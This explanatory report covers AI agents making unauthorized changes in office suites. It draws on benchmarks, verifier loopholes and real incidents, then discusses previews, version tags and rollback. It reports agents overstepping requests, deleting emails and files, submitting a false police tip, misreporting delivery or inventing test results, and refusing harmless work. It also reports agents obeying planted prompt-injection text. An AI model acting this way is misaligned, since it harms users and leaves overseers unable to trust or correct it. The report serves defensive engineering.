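A program scores the runs without help from a person or a model. It ignores the agent's tool calls that failed or only read something, and compares the rest with the list. It also replays the changes on a copy of the office to check whether they produce what the user wanted. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's emailed complaint about a technical fault. Four of the 11 models also commented on an internal ticket about the same fault. Such a run counts as successful if the client got the reply, but it still contains an unauthorized write.

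In 45 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, so any change a model made in these tasks before asking counts as unauthorized.

Each model attempted each task once, which gave 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. They made unauthorized writes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests and 8.4% of runs with clear ones. In 7.6% of all runs, an unauthorized write was visible to someone outside the organisation.

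The 89.2% figure slightly overstates how often agents succeeded, because the program counts all 495 runs of ambiguous tasks as successes, since those tasks have no goal to miss. On the 156 clear tasks, agents succeeded in 86.1% of runs. Unauthorized writes occurred in 60 (4.1%) of those 1,477 successful runs and in 85 (36%) of the 239 failed runs. In many of the failed runs, this was probably because the agent had made the requested change to the wrong object. A user who sees that a task has failed should therefore check for unauthorized changes before asking the agent to try again.

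Agents made unauthorized writes about twice as often where records were linked. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to a recurring series, an email thread or a set of related tickets, and 21.0% when related records were in different applications, compared with 9.4% when the target was isolated. The difference was much larger in ambiguous runs, where agents acted without asking in 76.1% of those involving a series or thread but only 10.6% of those with an isolated target. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the links may not be the whole cause. Still, a tenant has many such links, including nested groups and calendars that several teams share.

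### Differences between models

The models completed similar shares of the tasks but differed widely in how often they overstepped. These are the results from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, in percent of runs:

| Model | Met the goal | Any unauthorized write | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking | Unauthorized write visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 14.4 |
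| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 18.9 | 48.9 | 12.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 17.4 | 33.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 12.4 | 37.8 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 | 28.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 |

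DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in three times as many runs. An organisation that compared only their task completion rates would see little reason to prefer one over the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate partly because it was cautious. In 17.3% of runs on clear tasks, it asked an unnecessary question instead of acting, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told three of the models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. This cut unauthorized writes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

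All these models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced many of them, so the table is a poor guide to which model to buy now. But the tasks and scoring program are public, so an organisation can test the model it plans to use.

The rates also depend on how strictly one reads a request. Three volunteers judged 106 of the possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority view matched the program's verdict in 72 of the other 78 cases. Some people would find the extra ticket comment helpful. An organisation that cares only about writes visible to outsiders could use the 7.6% figure instead of the 15.2%.

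### From one task to fifty

A rate of 4.1% sounds low for a single task, but an office may give an agent dozens of tasks a week. If each task has a chance *p* of an unauthorized write and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.041 and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one affected task is 1 − 0.959⁵⁰, or about 88%, and the expected number is about two. The researchers' 95% interval for the rate runs from 2.2% to 6.4%, which gives a chance of between 67% and 96%. The agent would have completed all of the affected tasks, so the user would have little reason to look for a mistake.

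The calculation assumes that errors on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful. The 60 cases came from only 16 of the 36 templates used to write the clear tasks, so errors cluster in certain kinds of work. If an agent always overstepped on one kind of task in 25 and never on the others, an office that gave it a single kind of task 50 times would have a 4% chance of an error in every run and a 96% chance of no errors at all.

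The 4.1% is also an average over models with very different error rates. The published results imply that 19 of the 60 cases came from Qwen 3.5 Plus (137 successful runs), one from GPT-5.4 (132 runs), and none from Gemini 3.1 Pro (127 runs). At those rates, the chance of at least one unauthorized write in 50 tasks would be over 99% with Qwen and about 32% with GPT-5.4. The same calculation gives zero for Gemini, but 127 runs are too few to show that it never makes this error.

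Real offices differ from SABench in ways that could raise or lower the 4.1% rate. Every SABench task contains a deliberate trap, which most everyday requests probably don't. But the models received the whole simulated office as text, while an agent in a real tenant has to search for what it needs and may miss that two people are named Dana. The 4.1% also excludes ambiguous requests and failed tasks, where agents did worse. No task involved user accounts or groups, so the rate for those is unknown.

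### A simulated workspace with Drive and chat

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to a real tenant. The researchers built working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, and checked them against responses from real accounts. Agents use the same commands as on the real services, and the researchers compare the databases before and after each run.

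The benchmark has 44 tasks. Twenty are ordinary work, such as updating an on-call rota after checking who is on leave. The other 24 test safety by making a harmful action tempting, for example sharing a folder that contains confidential files. Safety tasks are scored from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that causes harm can score below 0. The unsafe action rate is the share of safety runs with a negative score.

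Li and colleagues ran six models 7,224 times across four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Some agents received ten general rules, such as changing only what the task requires, and instructions for using each service. Agents given both completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of the safety runs.

Without service instructions or general rules, agents in OpenClaw, a harness that works with any model, completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of the safety runs. They did little harm because they could hardly operate the tools. In the combinations where the researchers varied the instructions and rules separately, the instructions raised the unsafe action rate and the rules brought it back down. An organisation that gives an agent better documentation should repeat its safety tests, because the agent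 can do more damage.

More capable models were not reliably safer. With full help in OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the largest share of ordinary tasks (63%) but tied with GLM-5 and the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the highest unsafe action rate (23%). GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate (7%), partly because it refused to work in 39 runs after misreading a harmless warning. With only 24 safety tasks, differences of this size may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to assume that this year's newer models have solved the problem.

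Tasks that involved several services had an unsafe action rate about 10 percentage points higher than tasks that involved one, which fits SABench's finding about linked records. The two benchmarks' overall rates are not comparable because Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations and counted only harmful actions, while SABench counts every change outside the request, including harmless ones.

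### Four causes of a wrong change

A request can name the right object and still be ambiguous if it leaves out a limit the user took for granted. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example involving a computer's remote sign-in settings. The user wanted one new account with restricted access, but the agent turned on password sign-in for the whole machine. An administrator would know that the request applied only to the new account.

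Jones and colleagues searched for such failures by repeatedly rewording harmless requests and running them. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, this produced harm from up to 72.5% of their starting points in one group of tasks. The figure shows that such requests are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often people write them, because the researchers kept adjusting the wording to cause a failure.

In a **wrong target** error, the request is clear, but the agent acts on something similar. In one SABench task, the user wants a reply to the latest of several requests for a packet of documents, and the agent may answer an older one. The error rate in tasks of this type was 7.8%. In ClawsBench, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could not find a Slack channel, posted the message to Slack's automated assistant instead and reported that the intended person had received it. A check that compares the recipient's address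 with the one in the request would have helped, but asking the user to clarify would not, since the request was already clear.

**Overreach.** An agent may pick the right object and then do too much. In SABench tasks that tempted agents to do so, 11.0% of runs contained an unauthorized write. In another 6.5% of runs, in tasks where a change could spread, the agent did something like sending new invitations to outside partners after moving a meeting. Li and colleagues saw agents go too far both in opening access and in closing it:

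- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared a Drive folder that contained confidential contracts without reviewing its contents. In one harness it did this in all ten runs in which it had the service instructions, each time with a single call.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access from a blog draft that its owner had meant to be public.
- GLM-5 removed a person from the engineering team's Slack channel without checking whether that person was on leave.
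- Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a one-time clean-up of a mailbox, created more than 23 permanent filters.

Only the folder sharing can become irreversible, which happens once an outsider opens the folder. The owner of the blog draft can make it public again, and an administrator can put the person back in the channel. The filters are easy to delete, but people can easily overlook them, and until someone finds them they keep sorting mail that the user never asked the agent to touch.

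ClawsBench also tested indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in content that an agent may read. In one task, with the instructions in a document comment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed them in up to 90% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Some of the resistance across the benchmark was luck. In 7,224 runs, only one agent stated that it had recognised planted instructions, and Li and colleagues attribute the other cases of resistance to agents never reaching the text.

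Telling an agent to ignore instructions in documents can backfire. In another task, a legal review stated that nobody should amend certain contracts until the clients had been notified. In one harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the warning, classified it as a planted instruction under the researchers' safety rule, and changed all five contracts. A lawyer's warning and an attacker's command can both appear as text in a file, and telling them apart depends on knowing who wrote them and with what authority, which the file may not show.

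The causes call for different remedies. An agent can clear up an ambiguous request by asking the user, but one that has mistaken an attacker's text for the user's wishes has no reason to ask. In that case, narrower permissions limit the damage, and an approval step outside the model may also help limit it.

### Checks that look only for the requested result

An administrator checking an agent's work will usually look for the change they asked for. If they asked the agent to remove Dana from the finance group, they open the member list and see that she is gone, but they may not notice that the agent also removed Daniel.

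Automated tests can have the same gap. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the programs that decide whether an agent has passed two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday applications, and WorkArena uses forms in ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT support requests. Abrich took correct solutions, added an extra change or an error to each, and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result.

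One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from three colleagues who have not paid for a dinner. Abrich sent one of the requests twice, so one colleague received two demands, and the run still passed. The tests looked for a request to each person who owed money but did not count the requests. Across 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich repeated the last change in each correct solution. In 33 the repeat added no change that Abrich could count, in nine the tests caught it, and in six they passed a run with a duplicate. (Agents sometimes produce duplicates of this kind themselves when they retry a call.)

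WorkArena's test uses a script in the web page to detect extra changes. The script raises a flag if the agent fills in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the test reads it. When the test ran only after submission, it passed all 36 completed runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Running the test after every field caught many of these runs but still missed all eight in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last.

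The tests were much better at catching incomplete or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 runs in which Abrich had left something out or entered a wrong value. In the other nine, the omission made no difference because the form already held the right value. Abrich wrote all the changes by hand after reading the tests, so the counts show which errors the tests miss but not how often real agents make them. In a small sample of 13 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra that had passed the tests, one agent that was supposed to add songs to a queue also started playing music.

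A simple fix is to count the records. Abrich added a check on the number of new records to both affected kinds of task, and it rejected all six duplicates without failing any correct solution. Counting members would also catch Daniel's removal, because the finance group should have exactly one fewer member than before.

Even a full comparison of a tenant before and after a task would miss a file that the agent made public and then restricted again. The agent's list of tool calls would show both changes, but it can omit consequences that only a comparison reveals, such as the permissions a new file inherits from its folder. In a live tenant, colleagues also make changes during the task, and someone has to separate those from the agent's.

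### Incidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work on AI safety at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. She described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). The agent had worked well on a small test mailbox, but Yue explained that her real mailbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the record of its work to make room for more (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The shortened record omitted her instruction to ask first.

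OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, and that she tried to stop it remotely and then had to intervene in person. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. Her chances of recovering the messages would depend on whether the agent had moved them to the trash or deleted them permanently. None of the four causes quite fits, because her request was clear and nobody had planted anything in her mail. The agent lost a rule that existed only in its own working text, which is a good reason to keep such rules in software that the model cannot alter.

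On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox. They seem to have been ordinary files on his computer that Dropbox also copied to its servers, not documents in a suite like Google Workspace. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, says the files were recoverable because Claude couldn't reach Dropbox's version history. An agent with permission to purge old versions could have deleted those too.

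Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, deleted about 48,000 project files, also local, in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. This is a wrong-target error, and at more than 460 files a second, nobody could have stopped it by watching. In a cloud workspace, a shared folder or a nested group could mislead an agent in a similar way.

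Some mistakes reach outsiders. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model used a police form to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not rule out submitting forms. The tip did little harm because the police marked it as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. But Anthropic disclosed it only in October, by which time a Google or Entra account deleted in July could no longer be restored.

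These cases involve email, files and a web form. Mistakes with accounts, groups or calendars are less likely to make the news, since an administrator can, for example, add back a person whom an agent wrongly removed from a group. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 known cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count cannot give a rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. An organisation can get a better estimate for its own work by checking a random sample of an agent's completed tasks each month and comparing every logged change with what the user asked for.

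## Dry runs and previews

Checking a sample of completed tasks finds an agent's mistakes only after it has made them. A dry run reports what would change without changing it, so an administrator can notice that Daniel is on the list by mistake before he loses access. Some dry runs list everyone affected, while others are less useful because they confirm only that the agent has filled in its request correctly.

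### Fourteen inactive users

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to "remove inactive users from the sales group", which has 120 members. The request doesn't define "inactive", so the agent's software applies the company's usual rule of no sign-in for 90 days and finds 14 accounts. A useful preview would contain roughly the following:

| Part of the preview | Content |
|---|---|
| Group | Name, address and identifier |
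| Rule | No sign-in for 90 days, as of Monday at 16:00 |
| Accounts | 14, each with a name, identifier, last sign-in and leave status |
| Old and new values | Each person's current role and membership expiry date; no membership afterwards |
| Count | 120 members now, 106 afterwards |
| Access lost | Folders and applications that each person can reach only through this group |
| Messages | Who will get an automatic notice, and who will stop getting the group's mail |

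The manager reads the names and sees that three of the 14 are on leave. They fit the rule, but they will need the group when they come back, so the manager takes them off the removal list. That leaves 11 people to remove and 109 members in the group afterward.

The names mattered here, but the other parts catch other errors. If the agent had misread the rule as nine days and found 70 accounts, the count alone would have revealed the mistake. If it had picked the group for sales managers, the group's address would have shown that.

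Some of this information is hard to collect. Leave records are usually in a personnel system, not the directory, so the preview may have to rely on the manager's memory. Lost access is even harder to determine, because a person may also have access to a folder through a second group or through permission granted to them individually. Software that cannot work this out should mark the entry as incomplete, since reviewers could read a blank as "nobody loses access".

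### The agent's own description

An agent can also describe its plan in prose, such as "I'll remove 14 inactive users from the sales group." That sentence is accurate, but the manager would have approved it without learning about the three people on leave. The description can also be wrong, because the model writes it separately from its tool calls and nothing ensures that they match.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly on programmers' own computers. In one report, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. A written plan could have reassured the user by repeating the request word for word, without showing which files the agent would delete.

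Agents' accounts of what they had already done were no better. Of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had happened, and 11% described it making false statements, such as inventing test results. People post about failures more than successes, so these figures do not describe typical use. But they are a good reason to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, produce the preview by reading the finished tool calls and looking up each object they refer to.

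Showing the raw command is not enough either. Zhong and colleagues point out that an approval prompt typically displays a command but not its effects, and a harmless-looking command can change files that aren't named in it. Nested groups cause the same problem in a workspace.

### Google's command-line dry run

Google's command-line tool for Workspace, gws, has a dry-run option that prints a request without sending it. Poehnelt, who built the tool mainly for agents, explains in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* that the dry run checks the request locally, without contacting Google.

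According to the tool's documentation on Mintlify, the dry run checks that the required inputs are present and that the content has the right format. For example, it would catch a calendar event whose visibility is set to "invalid", because Google accepts only four values for that field. It does not check whether the object exists, whether the user has signed in and has permission to make the change, or whether the change would break one of the server's own rules.

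The documentation recommends a dry run before deleting a file, to verify "the exact file that will be deleted". But the result contains only a few technical fields and the web address of the request, which ends in the file's identifier. If the agent has confused the current contract with last year's, the dry run prints a valid identifier for the wrong contract. The documentation also advises agents to dry-run every request and proceed if it passes. This catches badly formed requests but not the wrong-target errors that SABench and ClawsBench found.

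A developer can build a better preview with the same tool. Before a deletion, the agent's software can use a read-only command to fetch the file's name, owner and access list, and show them next to the request. The skill files that come with gws include instructions to use the dry run for every change and to confirm writes and deletions with the user, but the model can fail to follow them.

In June, InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) reported that the project's notes described gws as "not an officially supported Google product" and warned of breaking changes, so the current version may behave differently. An administrator can check by dry-running a deletion with a made-up file identifier. If the dry run passes, the tool isn't checking whether files exist.

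### PowerShell's WhatIf option

Administrators of Microsoft 365 often work in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. Adding "-WhatIf" to a command makes PowerShell print the operation and its target instead of carrying it out. For a file deletion, it prints "Remove File" and the file's full path. This is more than gws prints, but it doesn't show who uses the file.

Microsoft's *about_CommonParameters* says that many commands offer WhatIf, particularly those that put data at risk, and that it is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for a whole session, but an agent that writes its own commands can turn it off for any of them.

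If a command has no WhatIf option, trying to use one normally makes PowerShell return an error and run nothing, which is a safe failure, as Microsoft shows in a guide for administrators. The command for purging email from many mailboxes at once is more dangerous. In *New-ComplianceSearchAction*, Microsoft lists WhatIf as an option but notes that it "doesn't work in Security & Compliance PowerShell", which is where administrators of the cloud service run the command. Microsoft does not explain whether the command ignores the switch and deletes the messages. The command's separate preview option works only on an organisation's own mail servers.

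One purge can remove up to ten messages from each of 50,000 mailboxes, or 500,000 in total. The command pauses for confirmation, but two other switches skip the pause, and an unattended agent would need one of them to finish its work. An agent could therefore add WhatIf as a precaution and one of these switches to avoid getting stuck, and end up with neither a preview nor a confirmation prompt. An organisation should test WhatIf on a disposable object for each command it plans to allow, and treat the command as having no preview until the test succeeds.

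### Trying out sign-in rules in Entra

Entra's Conditional Access policies decide who may sign in and under what conditions, such as from a particular country or with a second proof of identity. A mistake in one can lock out a whole company, so Microsoft provides two ways to test them.

In report-only mode, Entra evaluates a new policy at every sign-in and logs what the policy would have done, but does not enforce it. To change an existing policy, Microsoft recommends leaving it in force, making a report-only copy with the proposed change, and comparing the two sets of results. An agent could prepare the copy, and an administrator could switch it on a week later.

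Report-only results are strong evidence because they come from the organisation's own staff and devices, but they cover only people who sign in during the trial. A one-week test could miss an accountant who signs in only at the end of each month. Report-only mode also can't evaluate policies that apply to "user actions", such as registering a device. If a policy requires an approved device, people on Macs, iPhones and Android phones may get repeated requests to choose a certificate during the trial, unless the administrator excludes those devices.

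The What If tool (unrelated to PowerShell's WhatIf option) simulates a single sign-in. The administrator enters a person, an application and other conditions, and the tool lists the policies that would apply. It is useful for rare cases that a trial might not include, but Microsoft warns that it ignores dependencies between services. For example, Teams relies on Exchange Online, but the results for a simulated Teams sign-in leave out any policy on Exchange Online, even though that policy may affect a real sign-in.

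The tool can also give a misleading result if the administrator leaves conditions blank. Microsoft's example is a policy for anyone using Office 365 from the United States when the sign-in looks high-risk. If the administrator enters only a user's identifier, the old version shows that the policy applies. The new version, still in public preview, shows that it does not apply until the administrator also enters the application, location and risk level. EntraDiff's *What If Tool* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, still showed this difference in late August. An agent that runs the new version with some conditions missing could report that a policy affects nobody.

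### Drafts, suggestions and staged changes

A draft email is itself the message that gets sent, so the person checking it sees the exact text, attachments and addresses that will go out. But a group address looks the same whether the group has three members or 300, so software that prepares drafts for approval should add the number of recipients and mark any outside the organisation.

Suggestion mode does the same for documents. A reviewer of the expenses guide would have seen "60 days" struck out and "30 days" next to it. But a reviewer who accepts all 200 suggestions in a long document at once loses that benefit. An agent can also create a calendar event without guests, let the user check it, and then add the guests.

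These features hold back a single email or document. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds back all of an agent's changes to files on a computer. The agent works as usual and sees its own edits, but the system keeps them separate from the original files until the user commits them. The user reviews what the commands actually did, not a forecast that could be wrong.

In tests of YoloFS, 11 tasks included a command with a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its goal, but they were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with ordinary safeguards, and interrupted the user less.

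YoloFS works because it sits between the agent and the disk and can withhold every write. An organisation cannot simply install it in a cloud suite such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, where the provider applies a change to a group or meeting as soon as it accepts the request, and may email people about the change.

### Test tenants and a first run on one account

A test tenant is a separate copy of the suite with invented users. An agent can make real changes there, so a trial shows whether its commands work, what notices go out and whether an undo restores everything. It's the right place to try deletions. However, the invented directory is usually tidier than the real one. It may have no users who share a first name, no forgotten groups and no connection to the payroll system. The test tenant's licences may also enable different features.

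A test group inside the real tenant makes a dry run more realistic because the organisation's own settings and connected applications apply to it. The group can hold a few dummy accounts, each with awkward features such as a second address, a shared calendar and nested group membership. If a sign-in rule depends on the group, an administrator can remove one of these accounts from it, then use Entra's What If tool to see which policies still apply to that account.

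The last step before a bulk change is to run it on one real account. In the sales group example, the agent would remove one of the 11 people, and an administrator would check the next day that the person had lost only the intended access. A trial like this makes sense only for reversible changes, so a trial of account deletion should start with suspension.

A trial on one account shows what the operation does but doesn't check who is on the list, so an organisation also needs a preview. If the manager had skipped the preview and let the agent try one of the 14 accounts at random, the chance of picking someone on leave would have been 3 in 14, about 21%, and that person would probably not have noticed.

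Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent can apply a new policy to one group after another, which lets administrators compare results before the policy reaches everyone. The agent requires extra licences, so many tenants don't have it.

### Keeping the approved plan fixed

The manager approves the 11 removals late on Monday, and the agent carries them out on Tuesday morning. If the agent receives only the words "go ahead", it may return to the original request and search for inactive users again, which would put the three people on leave back on the list.

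To prevent this, the software should save the exact tool calls in the approved plan, with all their values filled in, where the model cannot edit them. On Tuesday it sends only those calls. The plan should refer to accounts and groups by their permanent identifiers, because an address can be reassigned from one Dana to another.

Arcjet, a security company, describes a simple preview in its command-line tool. A command that would change something stops and returns a list of the changes and the exact command to run if the user agrees. This keeps the agent from rewriting the request after approval. But the agent can run that command without asking anyone, so the approval needs a separate check. In Arcjet's example, the list shows only the new values, and the command would overwrite any edit a colleague made after the preview.

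A version tag deals with such edits. It is a short code that the provider changes whenever the object changes. Google's calendars use one named an "etag", and Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains how a program can make an update depend on it. Suppose an organiser wants to move a client meeting from 14:00 to 15:00:

1. The agent's software reads the event and gets its identifier, its current details and its etag, say "A".
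2. It saves a plan with the identifier, the etag, the old and new times and the 12 guests who will get a notice. The organiser approves the plan at 10:00.
3. At 10:20 a colleague adds a thirteenth guest, who is free only until 15:00. Google changes the event's etag to "B".
4. At 11:00 the software sends the approved update with the header "If-Match: A", which asks Google to apply it only if the etag is still A.
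5. Google finds B, refuses the update with error 412 ("Precondition failed") and leaves the event as it was. Nobody gets an email.
6. The software reads the event again and shows the organiser a new plan with 13 guests.

When Google's sample code gets error 412, it fetches the new version, changes the title and tries again. That is reasonable for a program that only corrects titles, but an agent that did the same with the meeting would move it to a time the new guest can't make. When the server refuses an approved change, the agent should return the plan to the person who approved it.

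Version tags can also cause needless refusals. A guest's reply is part of the event, so it probably changes the etag, and a plan for a meeting with 40 guests might never go through. The software can compare the two versions and continue if only the replies have changed, provided the organiser agreed beforehand.

A program editing a Google Doc can specify either a required revision or a target revision. If it specifies a required revision, Google applies the edit only if nobody has changed the document since that revision. A target revision lets Google merge the edit with colleagues' changes, and Google refuses the edit only if that revision is too old. Merging suits people writing together, but the merged text may differ from what the reviewer approved, so an approved edit should use a required revision.

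Not every object has a tag. Muhammad notes in *Gmail API ETag, If-Match, and history.list* that Google's documentation for Gmail messages does not include one. According to AIP, a set of design rules for APIs, a service that appears to support these conditions must never ignore them. A developer should still test this by sending an outdated tag and confirming that the service refuses it. Without a working tag, the software can reread the object immediately before changing it. This shortens the gap to a second or less, but a colleague could still edit the object in that time.

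Even a perfect tag covers only the object the agent is about to change. Suppose one of the 11 salespeople signs in on Monday evening. She is no longer inactive, but her sign-in doesn't alter the sales group, so a tag on the group would stay the same. The plan therefore has to record why each person is on it, and the software has to recheck those reasons before it acts. It can then take her off the plan and remove the other ten from the group, or stop and ask. The software can usually drop a name from the plan safely, but it should always need a new approval to add one.

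### Effects that no preview includes

A preview can include only the effects the software can predict, so it may miss how other systems react to a change. Suppose the company's customer database copies the sales group every night and reassigns the clients of anyone who is missing. The preview of the 11 removals was correct, but by Wednesday morning 11 people's clients belong to someone else. Putting the 11 back in the group may not return their clients. A trial on one account would have revealed the problem while affecting only one person's clients, as long as the administrator waited overnight before checking.

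An administrator who checks too soon may see a problem that is about to disappear, or miss one that has yet to appear. Entra takes time to recalculate dynamic groups, and an application that someone is already using may not reflect a lost membership until the next sign-in. The waiting time in a trial should be longer than the longest of these delays, which the organisation can measure with a test account.

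People's reactions are the least predictable effects of a change. A manager who sees that a salesperson is missing from the group may add them back without knowing why they were removed. If the change locks someone out of a price list the night before a client meeting, a colleague may email a copy to their personal address, and that copy will still be there after an administrator restores their access.

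## Rolling back a change

An administrator may want to undo a change after discovering an effect that no preview included. Rollback means returning a system, or part of it, to an earlier state. It works best if the agent's software prepares for it before making the change, because the old values may no longer exist afterwards.

### Saving, acting and undoing

For each call that changes something, the software that runs the agent can follow this procedure:

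1. Save the prior state, meaning every value that the call will overwrite.
2. Read the saved copy back to confirm it. If the copy is missing or incomplete, stop.
3. Write the planned call in a log, then send it. If the software crashes at this point, the log shows that a change may have happened.
4. Add the result to the log, including any identifier the provider returns. To stop sharing a folder, for example, the software needs the identifier of the access entry that it created.
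5. Read the object again and compare it with the plan.
6. If something is wrong, undo the logged changes, starting with the latest.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the second step on text files. They made the saved copy unavailable in 12 runs, and their software withheld the edit in all 12.

Retrying a change can overwrite the saved copy of the original setting. Suppose an agent opens a group to outsiders, the connection drops, and the software starts again from step 1. It reads the group's current setting, "anyone on the internet", and saves that as the prior state, so a later undo would leave the group open. The software should keep the first saved copy until someone has accepted the result.

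### Sagas and compensating actions

A job with several steps can fail halfway. Databases usually handle this with transactions, in which all the steps take effect or none do, and nobody sees the data while it is partly changed. An office suite can't treat a group change, a shared folder and an invitation this way, because each takes effect when the provider accepts it.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas suit jobs with several steps. Each step T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ has its own compensating action, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order. However, other people can see the completed steps and act on them before the system compensates for them.

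*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga pattern for AI agents. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If Cologne has no rooms, a basic saga cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, and pays any cancellation fees. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on each other, so it can cancel and replan only the affected part.

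SagaLLM stores each step's inputs, result and compensating action outside the model, because models lose track of details during long tasks. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to replan a family dinner after a flight delay, and its new plan left the oven unattended despite an explicit rule against it. The tests used planning problems, so although they support keeping rules and records outside the model, they don't measure how often a cancellation succeeds in a real service.

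*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses undo to let agents try out repairs on faulty cloud systems. Its safety rule, "transactional no-regression", requires agents to undo any attempted repair that makes the system worse before they try another. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Its agents can tell whether a repair helped because cloud systems raise alerts when something breaks, but a tenant raises no alert when the wrong person joins a group. Later systems such as *Atomix* (2026) apply transactional rules to agents' tool calls more generally.

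### Undoing three steps

Suppose a manager asks an agent to bring Dana into the office-move project, meaning Dana Patel. The agent instead adds Dana Price to the project group, shares the floor plans with her and invites her to Thursday's meeting.

| Step | Saved or logged | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the group | Whether Price was already a member, with her role and expiry date | Remove her if she was not a member before | Group mail she received, files she read |
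| Share the folder | The old access list and the identifier of the new entry | Delete the new entry | Copies she made, the automatic notice |
| Send the invitation | The event and its earlier guest list | Take her off the guest list and explain | The messages, and any plans she changed |

The first row shows why the software needs a record of the prior state as well as an undo command. If Price already belonged to the group, the agent's call changed nothing, and removing her would take away access she had before.

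A saga would withdraw the invitation first, then the folder access, then the group membership. Reverse order is a sensible default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the software started with the group membership, Price might spend a few minutes invited to a meeting whose papers she could not open. But she can read the floor plans until the software withdraws her folder access. If the plans are confidential, the software should withdraw that access first, since that compensating action does not depend on the other two.

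A compensating action can also fail, for instance because the manager has since lost the right to edit the folder. The log should record each completed compensation so that an administrator can see what is left to do.

### Keeping colleagues' later work

By the time someone notices a mistake, colleagues may have made other changes. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. One restores the whole saved file. Another restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to identify which changes came from the agent. They tried each method on four variants of the file, and all four gave the same result every time.

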